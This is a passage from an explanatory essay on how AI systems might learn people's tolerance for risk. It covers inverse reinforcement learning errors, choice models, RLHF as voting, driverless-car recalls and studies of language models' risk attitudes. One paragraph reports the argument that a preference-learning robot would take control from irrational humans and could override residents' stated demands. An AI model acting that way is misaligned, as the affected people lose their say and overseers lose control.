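A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality, the simpler form of logit choice, can still learn which behaviour is best despite almost any pattern of mistakes, as long as drivers' most common action in each situation is the best one. But a shared bias can break this condition. If most drivers underestimate the danger of speeding, they may usually speed when holding steady would serve their own aims better, and the program will learn that speeding is best.

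None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong probabilities for what follows an action. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, however small the error in either, the learned reward can have almost nothing to do with the true one. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all behaviour identically, to 1, when they rank it in opposite orders, and the learned reward can end up about halfway along that scale. In their 2022 paper, they had supposed that a discount factor and probabilities close to the truth would give a similar reward.

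A wrong discount factor could distort an estimate of how bad people consider a delayed harm. For example, a worker might be only just willing to accept, for extra pay, an exposure that will cause an illness in 30 years. The illness counts for 40% as much as it would today if the yearly discount factor is 0.97, and 21% if it is 0.95. If the true factor is 0.97 and the analyst assumes 0.95, the analyst will overestimate how bad the worker considers the illness by 87%. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary considerably, so an error of this size is plausible.

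The worst case is far worse because this theorem, like the earlier one about new environments, allows rewards of any size. Huge rewards and penalties at different times can cancel out under one discount factor and leave a large remainder under another. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out strange rewards may avoid the problem, as long as the true reward isn't ruled out too. A model with only two weights, one for time and one for death, rules out many possible rewards.

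Small errors in the record of behaviour can also change which preference is inferred. Suppose one driver speeds on 50.1% of trips and another on 49.9%. Under logit choice, the first prefers speeding and the second prefers not speeding, so miscounting a few trips in a thousand could reverse either conclusion. The mistake matters little if both drivers are almost indifferent. But someone with a strong preference who chooses very erratically could produce the same near-even split, and then the mistake would matter much more.

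### Simulated people with known biases

These theorems describe what can go wrong, but the typical error may be smaller. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured the typical error by simulating people with a known reward and a known bias. They could not use real people because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the inferred one against it.

Each bias was a change to the equation that a perfect planner would use. Some simulated people were optimistic about what would happen, some overestimated their control over events, and others looked only a few steps ahead. In one set of tests, the simulated people moved around random worlds with ten states and two actions. A program observed up to 30 steps and assigned a probability to each of 64 possible reward functions.

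When the program treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. Ignoring the behaviour leaves the true reward with a probability of 1 in 64, and a confident wrong inference pushes it lower. In another test, a person who didn't plan far ahead walked to a nearby prize because a better one was too far away for them to consider. A program that assumed foresight inferred that the nearby prize was almost as good as the distant one. The same error would make a worker who never thinks 30 years ahead appear not to mind an illness that takes 30 years to develop.

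Better models of people's biases removed much of the error. In many cases, the program did far better than with the Boltzmann assumption if it assumed the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength. It also did better when it modelled short-sightedness with the wrong equation. These results are more encouraging than the worst-case theorems and suggest that psychologists' rough knowledge of common biases could be useful.

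Some biases can even make preferences easier to infer. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic with one of four possible rewards, and a program tried to infer which one from the driver's behaviour. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged in much the same way under all four, and the program typically gave the true reward a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, that probability was 50%, because a driver who cared enough about speed now went off the road to overtake.

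However, the program had an advantage it would not have with real people, who combine several biases, including some that nobody has described. The researchers also had to decide in advance what counted as a bias. Chan and colleagues include loss aversion, whereas Ratliff and Mazumdar's method, described earlier, learns it as part of how a person values outcomes. Two programs could therefore fit the same choices equally well, with one treating a strong dislike of losses as a bias and the other treating it as part of what the person wants.

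### When more caution looks like less

The logit model also has a specific flaw when it represents risk aversion. Economists often use a utility function with constant relative risk aversion, in which a single number r describes how cautious someone is:

u(x) = x^(1−r) ÷ (1−r), or ln(x) if r = 1

A person with r = 0 is risk neutral, and higher values of r mean more caution. Suppose a safer gamble pays $40 or $32 at even odds, and a riskier one pays $77 or $2 at even odds. A more cautious person should be more likely to choose the safer gamble, but the logit model with one unit of noise (β = 1) gives a different pattern.

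| r | Chance of choosing the safer gamble, logit model | Amount to add to both prizes of the riskier gamble to make it as good | Chance of choosing the safer gamble, random-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | None (the safer gamble needs $3.50) | 41% |
| 0.25 | 75% | $2.00 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 86% | $6.20 | 71% |
| 1 | 74% | $12.30 | 89% |
| 2 | 56% | $19.80 | 99% |

In the logit column, the probability of choosing the safer gamble rises until r is about 0.5 and then falls, so someone who chooses it 75% of the time could have an r of about 0.25 or just under 1. Someone with the lower r values the riskier gamble as much as a certain $33, and someone with the higher r values it as much as a certain $13. More observations of the same choice would measure the 75% more precisely, but they wouldn't show which r the person has.

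The flaw arises because the noise has a fixed size in units of utility, while the differences in utility between prizes shrink as r rises. When r is 2, the utility of x dollars is −1/x, so every prize in the example has a utility between −0.5 and −0.01. The expected utilities of the two gambles then differ by only 0.23 units, and one unit of noise makes the choice almost random, even though this person would intensely dislike the riskier gamble.

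In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) prove that this happens with every pair of gambles where less cautious people prefer one and more cautious people prefer the other. Beyond some level of r, the model predicts that people take the riskier gamble more often as they become more cautious. Larger prizes make the problem worse. As all the prizes in the example grow in proportion, that level falls towards about 0.15, the value of r at which the two gambles are equally attractive.

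Apesteguia and Ballester recommend a random-parameter model, in which a person's r varies from one choice to the next and the person always chooses correctly for the current r. The chance of choosing the safer gamble is then

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−λ × (r − 0.15)))

where λ measures how little r varies. The last column of the table uses a λ of 2.5 and rises all the way. The model has its own weakness, because it implies that nobody ever chooses a gamble that is worse in every respect. Real people sometimes do, so Apesteguia and Ballester add a small chance of a slip.

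The choice of model matters with real data. For 253 Danish adults who had chosen between pairs of gambles, the logit model gave an average r of 0.66 and the random-parameter model gave 0.75. Among the most cautious fifth, the estimates were 1.47 and 1.87. The logit model thus underestimated caution most among the most cautious people, which would be a serious fault in a system meant to learn how much danger people accept.

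Keffert and Schweizer (2024) reply in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* that the problem lies partly in the choice of gambles. Suppose two gambles each have a 50% chance of paying $4. Otherwise, one pays $10 and the other pays $9 or $12 with equal probability. Someone who thinks almost entirely about the worst outcome sees $4 in both and hardly cares which they get, while a moderately cautious person may more clearly prefer the gamble with the $10 payoff. It is therefore reasonable for a model to predict near-random choices from the more cautious person, and this pair of gambles is a poor test of risk aversion.

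This defence does not cover the gambles in the table. Keffert and Schweizer prove that when each gamble has two outcomes with matching probabilities, as here, the strength of the preference for the safer one, measured in money, rises steadily with r. The third column shows this. The logit model is therefore at fault, and Keffert and Schweizer share the concern about its standard form. They propose keeping random errors but applying them to that amount of money instead of to utility. The probability of choosing the safer gamble then also rises with r for all such pairs.

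In their analysis of the Danish data, the logit model's estimates of individual risk aversion fall in a narrow range if the model assumes the same level of noise for everyone. Estimating each person's noise separately brings most of the estimates into line with those from the other models. A system that used a single level of noise for a whole population could therefore make people's attitudes to risk look more alike than they are.

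Skalse and Abate found that assuming the wrong level of noise is harmless if the learned reward can grow or shrink to compensate, because this leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. Here, however, r sets both the person's caution and the size of the utility units, so an error in the noise level changes the estimate of r. If the person in the example really chose with β = 2, the same 75% would imply an r of about 0.19 or 1.4.

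### Whether a true preference lies beneath the errors

All these methods of separating preferences from errors assume that a preference exists. In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a welfare criterion that assumes less. It ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available, however the choice is presented. If the presentation changes which one the person chooses, the criterion does not rank them.

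The criterion gives a range for the airport residents discussed earlier, who would pay $100 to remove a risk but demand $300 to accept it. If the risk is 1 in 100,000, these amounts imply VSLs of $10 million and $30 million. A measure that costs $5 million per death prevented is worth having on either figure, and one that costs $40 million is not worth having on either. If the cost is between $10 million and $30 million, the residents' choices conflict, and the criterion can't determine whether the measure is worth having. An AI system could learn such a range from behaviour without deciding which choices were mistakes, although the range might be too wide to settle many real decisions.

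Bernheim and Rangel also allow an analyst to narrow the range by discarding choices when there is evidence that people misunderstood their options. Discarding the answers of residents who confused 1 in 100,000 with 1 in 1,000 would be easy to defend. Discarding the $300 is harder to justify, because a resident may understand the risk and still feel that giving up safety is worse than failing to gain it. Calling that feeling an error requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

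In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a deeper objection. Much of behavioural economics, they argued, treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a shell of psychological errors, and tries to recover the agent's preferences by removing the shell. But psychology gives no reason to believe that this agent exists. A person with complete information, unlimited attention and full self-control might still want cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is, and wanting different things in the two cases would break no rule of logic.

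The objection undermines the assumption that removing every error would leave one exact rate of exchange between money and danger. People can still have stable preferences about risk. Almost everyone would pay a dollar to avoid a 1 in 100 chance of death, however an interviewer phrased the question. Keffert and Schweizer note that a model that splits behaviour into preferences and errors is attractive to a policymaker who wants to serve the preferences and ignore the errors. They also cite recent models of choice that include randomness but no fixed underlying preference. A good fit from a model that assumes the split is therefore weak evidence that behaviour actually divides that way.

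The assumption matters when a machine acts on what it has learned. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a robot that best served an irrational human's preferences would take control away from that human. If a system concluded that the residents' true figure was $100, it could treat their demand for $300 as a bias and approve a new runway with compensation of $150 each. A system that kept the whole range of possible figures would have no basis for overruling them.

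## Whose risk tolerance counts as society's?

Suppose each resident of a town knew the dangers they faced and always traded money for safety at a consistent personal rate. The town could still lack a single rate, because residents' rates may differ. If 60% of them have a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $4 million and 40% have one of $20 million, the mean is $10.4 million and the median is $4 million.

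The difference matters when the town has to decide something together. If it has 100,000 residents, a flood wall that lowers everyone's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 would avert one death on average. Suppose the wall costs $8 million, or $80 per resident. The less cautious 60% of residents would each pay up to $40 for it, and the other 40% would each pay up to $200. That adds up to $10.4 million, so the wall passes a cost-benefit test, but 60% would vote against an $80 charge. However much data it had, an AI system that learned from the vote would put the town's VSL below $8 million, while one that learned from what residents spend on their own safety would put it at $10.4 million.

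### Adding, voting and weighting

Cost-benefit analysis adds up what people would pay. *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (Linnerooth-Buyer, 1993) explains the method's main ethical premise, the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, which holds that a policy is worthwhile if the people who gain could more than compensate those who lose, even if they never do. The wall meets this criterion because the town could raise $8 million by charging cautious residents $170 and the others $20, which would leave everyone better off. The wall still meets it if the town charges everyone $80, although each of the less cautious residents is then $40 worse off.

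Adding up dollars also assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk notes that this gives affluent people more influence, which analysts can correct by adjusting for income. Suppose that the cautious residents are five times as rich as the others, and that an extra dollar is worth a fifth as much to them. Measured in poorer residents' dollars, the wall's benefits come to $4 million and the flat charge costs $5.4 million, so the wall fails the cost-benefit test. A tax proportional to income would instead cost each poorer resident about $31 and each richer resident about $154. Everyone would then gain and vote for the wall. A town's vote on a safety measure therefore depends on who pays as well as on how much danger people will accept.

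Voting gives everyone equal influence but ignores how strongly they feel. With more than two options, it can also produce contradictions:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Wall | Sirens | Nothing |
| One third | Sirens | Nothing | Wall |
| One third | Nothing | Wall | Sirens |

Two thirds of the town's residents prefer the wall to sirens, two thirds prefer sirens to nothing, and two thirds prefer nothing to the wall. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. If the town held these three votes in different years, its decisions would contradict one another even though each resident's preferences were consistent. An observer who treated the town as a single person would wrongly conclude that its people had no stable preferences.

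The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a form of adding follows from two assumptions. The first is that every individual, and society as a whole, maximises expected utility. The second is that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum:

society's utility = w₁ × u₁ + w₂ × u₂ + …

Here u₁ is the first person's utility and w₁ is its weight. The theorem does not determine the weights, so someone still has to decide how to compare one person's utility with another's.

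Inferring a society's risk tolerance from unanimous choices assumes that people agree on the probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both prefer to fight only because their beliefs contradict each other. Earlier researchers had proved that if society must follow every unanimous preference, including this kind, it can't combine people with different beliefs without making one of them a dictator. Gilboa and colleagues require society to follow unanimity only where people agree on the probabilities, and show that it can then combine both their utilities and their beliefs. Drivers who all considered themselves safer than average might unanimously support a higher speed limit for much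 the same reason as the duellists. An AI system that ignored those beliefs would infer a tolerance for danger that none of the drivers has.

Harsanyi's theorem allows people to differ in risk aversion as long as everyone maximises expected utility, because the shape of each person's utility function already reflects their risk aversion. Expected utility can't represent some other kinds of caution, such as that of a driver who considers only the worst tenth of possible trips. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) cites several papers showing that, with more general preferences, it is again hard to respect unanimity without creating a dictator.

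### The voting rule inside a training method

Developers of chatbots often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a program learns a score for each answer. The usual version treats all the comparisons as if they came from one person who follows logit choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if the comparisons come from people who disagree, the program ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule, when it has unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the others.

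Suppose a program learns from the town's residents, who compare doing nothing, buying the $8 million wall, and buying the same wall from a builder who charges $9 million.

| Option | Share who prefer it to doing nothing | Share who prefer it to the $8 million wall | Share who prefer it to the $9 million wall | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| $8 million wall | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
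| $9 million wall | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The program ranks the $8 million wall first, although most residents would rather have no wall. If nobody had mentioned the $9 million wall, doing nothing would have won by 60% to 40%. The less cautious majority could also exploit the rule by falsely saying that they preferred the $9 million wall to the cheaper one. The cheaper wall's count would then fall to 40%, and doing nothing would come first.

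The Borda count matches the cost-benefit test here only by luck. If the cautious residents had a VSL of $9.5 million instead of $20 million, they would still rank the three options in the same order, and the program would still choose the wall. But the town would value the wall at only $6.2 million, less than it costs. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons like these. They describe a college admissions chatbot. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for poor students. Training on the users' comparisons would remove this information, even though a minority badly needs it and the majority finds it only slightly annoying.

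*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics back to 1929 and explains that near-duplicate options, like the second wall, are especially common when a language model writes many versions of the same answer. It also notes that many developers treat disagreement as noise and first replace each split verdict with the majority's choice. This step resembles routine data cleaning, but it changes the voting rule to one that counts how many head-to-head contests an option wins, and under that rule the town would do nothing.

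Real reward models also have to score new options by their features, which can make them rank an option above one that everyone prefers to it. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that other training formulas correspond to other voting rules, so developers can choose a rule deliberately. Asking each person for more than one comparison also helps. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views, but two can, under fairly mild conditions.

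### Risks that people impose on others

Everyone in the town shares both the flood risk and the cost of the wall, but many public risks fall on one group while another gets most of the benefit. Private choices are a poor guide to society's tolerance for these risks. Mountaineers' climbs show how much danger they accept in order to climb, but not that they are entitled to expose a neighbour to the same danger or that the neighbour would agree to it.

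The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a right not to have others put one's health or property at risk, which holds unless something overrides it. Requiring everyone's actual consent would be unworkable, because any resident could veto all driving in town. Requiring each risk to benefit the person who bears it would also stop most traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's journey. But the pedestrian may gain from a system in which everyone is free to drive. People can also exchange different risks, as when two districts each live with fumes from a factory that supplies the other.

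Such exchanges can still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while the other class lives in safety. The final version of the rule therefore allows people to expose someone to a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

A defender of cost-benefit analysis can reply that this kind of fairness may lead to more deaths. In one of Hansson's examples, a chemical plant has a gas leak that only one repairman can fix, with a 90% chance of dying in the attempt. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10. Hansson argues that a rational decision-maker may refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair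 to him. The reply seems stronger in this case, since the neighbours have not consented either and about nine more deaths would be expected if the gas were released. It is weaker for a factory that puts the same district at risk year after year for the benefit of people elsewhere, when the owners could afford a filter or compensation.

An AI system that followed Hansson's rule would still need to learn individual risk tolerances to know whether each person gains from the arrangement as a whole. But it would not add these tolerances up, and it could not learn from private choices whether the arrangement was fair. If the airport residents discussed earlier have a right to their present safety, the $300 they demanded is a more appropriate figure for judging a new runway than the $100 they offered.

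### One disaster or a hundred separate deaths

Societies also have to decide whether one accident that kills 100 people is worse than 100 separate deaths. Linnerooth-Buyer compares three risks that each threaten 1,000 people and kill one of them on average.

| Type of risk | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Separate | Each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying |
| Partly shared | There is a 1 in 10 chance that everyone faces a 1 in 100 risk, and otherwise nobody is in danger |
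| Disaster | There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does |

In all three cases, each person's own chance of dying is 1 in 1,000. People who cared only about their own survival would therefore pay the same to remove any of the three dangers, and a cost-benefit analysis would treat the dangers equally. But people may also dread losing their whole community, or dislike a danger whose outcome they can't influence. Linnerooth-Buyer distinguishes an aversion to large numbers of deaths from an aversion to sharing a collective fate, and suggests the second may be easier to defend. The first seems to imply that a person's life is worth more if they die alongside many others.

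Avoiding large accidents can also mean accepting more deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death with a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty. Someone who prefers the first accepts twice as many expected deaths to avoid the larger accident. If a government that values a statistical life at $10 million counted every death in a disaster three times, it would spend up to $30 million to avert one of those deaths while refusing to repair a dangerous road at $11 million per death averted.

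Minimising expected deaths reliably saves the most lives when there are many similar decisions, as there are about road safety, because good and bad luck even out. Hansson gives this as a reason to treat the largest disasters differently, since nothing could even out a nuclear war. An accident that kills 100 people in a large country is much closer to the road safety case, so the number of deaths alone seems a weak reason to give it extra weight. A better reason would be that the accident destroys something that separate deaths would leave intact, such as a village's only school, and an analyst can count that loss directly. Wages and driving records can't settle whether accidents that kill many people at once should get extra weight, because they are mostly about people who die one or a few at a time.

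### Choosing from behind a veil

One way to make people consider everyone's interests is to ask them to choose a society without knowing what position they would have in it. Harsanyi assumed they would have an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that they would choose the society with the highest expected utility. The philosopher John Rawls gave them no probabilities and argued that they would choose the society in which the worst position is as good as possible. In Harsanyi's version, people who dislike risk to themselves should dislike inequality to the same degree.

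*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 300 people selected to match the UK population by age, sex and party support. Participants considered five lives, from one with a wonderful job, close family and plenty of sport to one of disability, poverty and constant loneliness. In the personal questions, they chose between a certain life and a medical gamble that could lead to a better life or a worse one, or sometimes death. In the societal questions, they acted as policymakers and chose between the same life for everyone and a policy that would help some people and harm others. They knew the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose.

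The chance of the worse outcome began at 1 in 2 and fell in steps, to as little as 1 in a million, until the participant accepted. If someone is indifferent when the chance is p, a loss matters to them λ times as much as the gain, where

λ = (1 − p) ÷ p

Typical participants accepted a 1 in 5 chance of the worse life for themselves, but not a 1 in 2 chance. Cooper and colleagues took a value between these, about 0.32, which gives a λ of 2.2. For society, typical participants accepted a 1 in 10 chance but not 1 in 5, which gives a λ of 6.1. When the worse outcome for society was death, they accepted only a 1 in 100 chance, and λ was about 31.

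When the questions about death are excluded, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk, 87% were averse to inequality, and 73% were more averse to inequality than to personal risk. The two attitudes correlated at 0.62, so Harsanyi's link between them holds only in part. Neither was related to political views, though a sample this size could miss a weak relationship. If these answers reflect real preferences, an AI system that learned from people's private gambles would take more risks with the public than people would want.

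The experiment doesn't show why participants were more cautious for society. The personal questions always came first and concerned medicine, while the societal ones concerned policy. A policymaker may also be cautious out of responsibility for other people's lives rather than from a dislike of inequality. And like other stated preferences, the answers had no consequences.

The choice between mean and median mattered here too. Average life satisfaction in the UK was 7.45 out of 10. Cooper and colleagues calculated the level that, if shared by everyone, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. Based on the societal answers, this level was 6.53 using the mean of participants' utilities and 5.69 using the median. Correcting for people's tendency to overweight small probabilities brought both figures closer to the average, but the size of the correction is uncertain because nobody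 had measured this tendency for probabilities below 1 in 100.

### From accepted to acceptable

However a society combines its members' choices, the result describes the risk they accept, which may not be acceptable, partly because some of them are poor. The low VSLs in poor countries can help those countries decide how best to spend their own safety budgets. But they don't justify a rich country sending its toxic waste there, even if the recipients agree to the price, because better-off people might refuse the same offer. Similarly, sawmill workers' willingness to take a dangerous job doesn't justify the danger if they took it because the only other local employer had closed.

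People's apparent acceptance of a risk can be meaningless if they don't know the risk exists. Hansson describes a substance that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10% to 10.5%. It causes five extra cases, but no study of those people could distinguish the increase from chance. Nobody would complain, and an AI system that treated silence as consent would conclude that people accepted a risk of 1 in 200. When people discuss lethal risks openly, the levels they most often propose as too low to worry about are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

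Accepting a danger also means little if people could not refuse it, as in Lederberg's reactor example. Their behaviour once they have an alternative is more informative. If villagers stop drinking from a polluted river as soon as a water pipe arrives, their earlier habit showed only that they needed water.

Custom is better evidence of risk tolerance when people understand a danger, can easily avoid it and enjoy the benefits themselves. For example, rich and poor people swim in the sea, drownings make the local news, and anyone can stay on the beach. If people keep swimming after the council publishes the number of deaths, it is reasonable to infer that they find the risk acceptable, and an AI system would need a strong reason to overrule them.

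Driving is a harder case. Most adults both impose its risks and benefit from it, the kind of exchange Hansson's rule allows. But children and people without cars bear the risks with fewer of the benefits, and many drivers have no other way to get to work. The long history of driving is good evidence that people want cars, but much weaker evidence that they find the current number of road deaths acceptable.

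## What have AI systems trained on human data learned about risk?

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2024), the study of 110 million trips mentioned at the start, is the largest published test of learning preferences from behaviour. The researchers' program gave every stretch of road in the world a penalty, then adjusted the penalties until the routes with the lowest total penalty resembled the ones people had taken.

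### What 110 million trips reveal

The reported improvement of 16–24% is relative. Google's earlier method chose the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. It matched a driver's entire route on 42.8% of trips, and the new method did so on 49.6%, about 16% more. The 24% improvement was for mopeds and other two-wheelers in a smaller group of cities. These figures measure how well the program forecasts choices, the first of the three things a system might learn from behaviour.

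Barnes and colleagues list safety among the things travellers weigh, but the road features they name include no measure of crashes. Those features are predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit, road type and changes of street name. If drivers avoid a dangerous road, the program learns only that they avoid it.

Suppose drivers will spend at most two extra minutes to avoid a road that adds 1 in 10 million to their risk of death. At the federal value of time used earlier, two minutes are worth about 73 cents, which implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $7.3 million. If half of their dislike of the road comes from potholes, the VSL is $3.6 million. The program would recommend the same route in both cases, so better recommendations don't show that it has found the right VSL.

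Much of the program's success came from road scores that have no stated reason. In nine test cities, a neural network that scored roads by their features raised the share of exact matches from 42.7% to 46.3%. Giving each stretch of road its own adjustable score as well raised the share to 50.3%. These individual scores are why the full model has 360 million parameters. In Nottingham, one of them corrected a mistake in the map, which marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. That correction improved the routes but had nothing to do with what drivers want.

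The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so some of them were probably following Google's advice. The model does not include chance, unlike the simulator study in which ten drivers followed an erratic car. It could therefore at best learn an average penalty for danger on each road, and could not distinguish a cautious driver from one who considers crashes especially bad. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that several reward functions can produce the same trips and that their own function will include some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

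### The rolling stop

A program that drives a car has to obey the law as well as suit its users, unlike one that only recommends routes. In October 2020, Tesla released software that let some of its cars roll through all-way stops, junctions where every driver must stop. Human drivers do this often enough that Americans have a name for it, the "California stop".

Tesla described the feature in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US regulator, NHTSA. The car could roll through a junction at up to 5.6 mph if the driver had enabled the feature, every road at the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and the car detected no relevant moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists. After two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature. Tesla accepted in the filing that rolling stops may increase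 the risk of a collision, but said it knew of none. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

The absence of known crashes can't show whether rolling through stop signs was worth the risk. Suppose each roll saves two seconds, worth about 1.2 cents. At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, that is worthwhile only if the added risk of death is below about 1 in 1.2 billion. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk was that low would have required each of the 53,822 cars to roll through about 65,000 stop signs without a single death.

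The filing describes a feature that Tesla designed, not one that a program learned from data. But a program that imitated human drivers would face the same conflict. Driving records would suggest that people accept rolling stops, while traffic law would suggest that they don't. Both the practice and the law could be reasonable, because a rule for everyone has to allow for drivers who wrongly think the junction is empty, and pedestrians can rely on the law without guessing what each driver has seen.

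A second recall, in 2023, covered 362,758 Teslas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) warned that the software could break "local traffic laws or customs", for instance by driving through a light that had been yellow for some time. Tesla did not agree with the regulator's analysis but recalled the cars. The report treats both law and custom as standards for machines, but it gives no guidance for junctions where drivers customarily break the law.

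### Copying people's driving or their trade-off

Developers of driverless cars now face similar choices about how assertive to be. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that the driverless taxi company Waymo has tried to make its cars "confidently assertive". They will now cross a double line to pass a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. The article also includes a friend's account of a Waymo rolling through a stop sign, but one anecdote does not show that the cars do so regularly.

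Waymo told the newspaper that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. It has since reported that its cars spared at least 841 people an injury over 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. These figures don't show how the more assertive driving style affects safety, but they raise the question of what such a car should copy from human drivers.

Suppose a driverless car were 91% less dangerous than a human driver at any given speed. In the earlier model of a driver who wants only to save time and avoid death, the same trade-off would lead the car to drive about 62% faster than a human, with 38% fewer deaths per mile. If the car copied human speeds instead, it would be much safer than that trade-off requires. A car that copied what people do would therefore drive much more slowly than one that copied what they care about. Pedestrians might reject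 the faster car even if it killed fewer of them than human drivers do.

In driver-assistance systems, the driver may make part of this choice. The 2023 filing mentions a setting that lets Tesla drivers adjust the car's speed relative to the limit. But a car can also speed because it has the limit wrong. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Belgian test of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in which the car averaged 44 km/h in 55% of the 30 km/h zones and displayed the wrong limit in 90% of the zones. The speed alone would suggest that the car had learned to speed from impatient human drivers, but the display suggests that it had the limit wrong. Observers of human drivers can rarely see so directly what limit a driver believes applies.

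The same question may arise in the United States. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA was reviewing a petition in October 2026 that covers about 1,000 vehicles.

### The risks that language models take

Language models learn about risk mainly from what people write, and developers then train them further to be helpful and safe. A model's attitude to risk, meaning the pattern in its choices, is different from its knowledge of other people's attitudes. A cautious doctor may correctly predict that a patient will go on smoking, and a model that makes cautious choices could likewise predict reckless ones.

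Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, measured the models' own attitudes to risk. In their study, 100 people and six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) flew a simulated drone through wind, decided how urgently patients needed care, and divided money between safer and riskier investments. Each participant rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted the decisions into five levels from most cautious to most aggressive.

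Asking for the danger rating has an advantage over wage studies, which have to guess what workers believe. If two models give the same rating but act differently, they seem to differ in their attitude to risk rather than their perception of danger. But a rating of 60 may mean different things to different models. In the drone task, a model might also make few corrections because it failed to notice the wind, and this poor flying could be mistaken for boldness.

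Most models were consistent within a task. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported similar levels of danger, it made its most common choice 99.7% of the time on average, compared with 80.3% for Grok 4. The order of the six models from most cautious to most aggressive was identical in the patient and investment tasks, which would be very unlikely by chance. The drone task fits this order only if Grok 4 is excluded, because Grok 4 was the most aggressive model in that task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the correlation between the drone task and each of the others was 0.33 and not statistically significant. The evidence that models have a general attitude to risk is therefore good for the patient and investment tasks, but weaker when the drone task is included.

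Sun and colleagues also found that the models covered a much narrower range of attitudes than people did. Some of this difference is expected, since six people picked at random would typically cover only about half the range that a hundred people would. They suspect that training on human feedback pulls models towards an average attitude. This is plausible because pooled comparisons work like a vote, but the experiment did not test it.

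### How safety training changes a model's choices

An experiment in *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) did change the training. The researchers first measured the risk attitudes of 50 language models with five tasks. In one, the model has $10 and can bet any part of it on an asset with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake. Each dollar bet gains about 16 cents on average, so a risk-neutral player would bet all $10. Some models did so consistently, and others bet nothing.

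Models with better safety ratings tended to be more cautious, but the ratings explained less than 10% of the variation in the two tasks that the paper highlights. To test for cause and effect, Ouyang and colleagues further trained five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The examples dealt with matters such as refusing to explain how to build a bomb, and did not cover investing. Each 10% rise in a model's score for ethical answers reduced its risk-taking by 2–8%, depending on the task.

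Mistral-7B, a small model that had received little safety training, changed the most. Its average bet fell from $5.65 to $1.05. When the researchers raised the budget to $100, its average bet fell from $58.75 to zero. GPT-4o, which already gave more than 90% of the expected ethical answers, hardly changed. The effect may matter less for heavily trained commercial models, or those models may already have become more cautious during their original training.

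Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the caution persists even when a prompt tells the model to love risk. But the average scores in their investment task can also be interpreted differently. The task uses a scale from 0, investing nothing in a stock market fund, to 10, investing everything.

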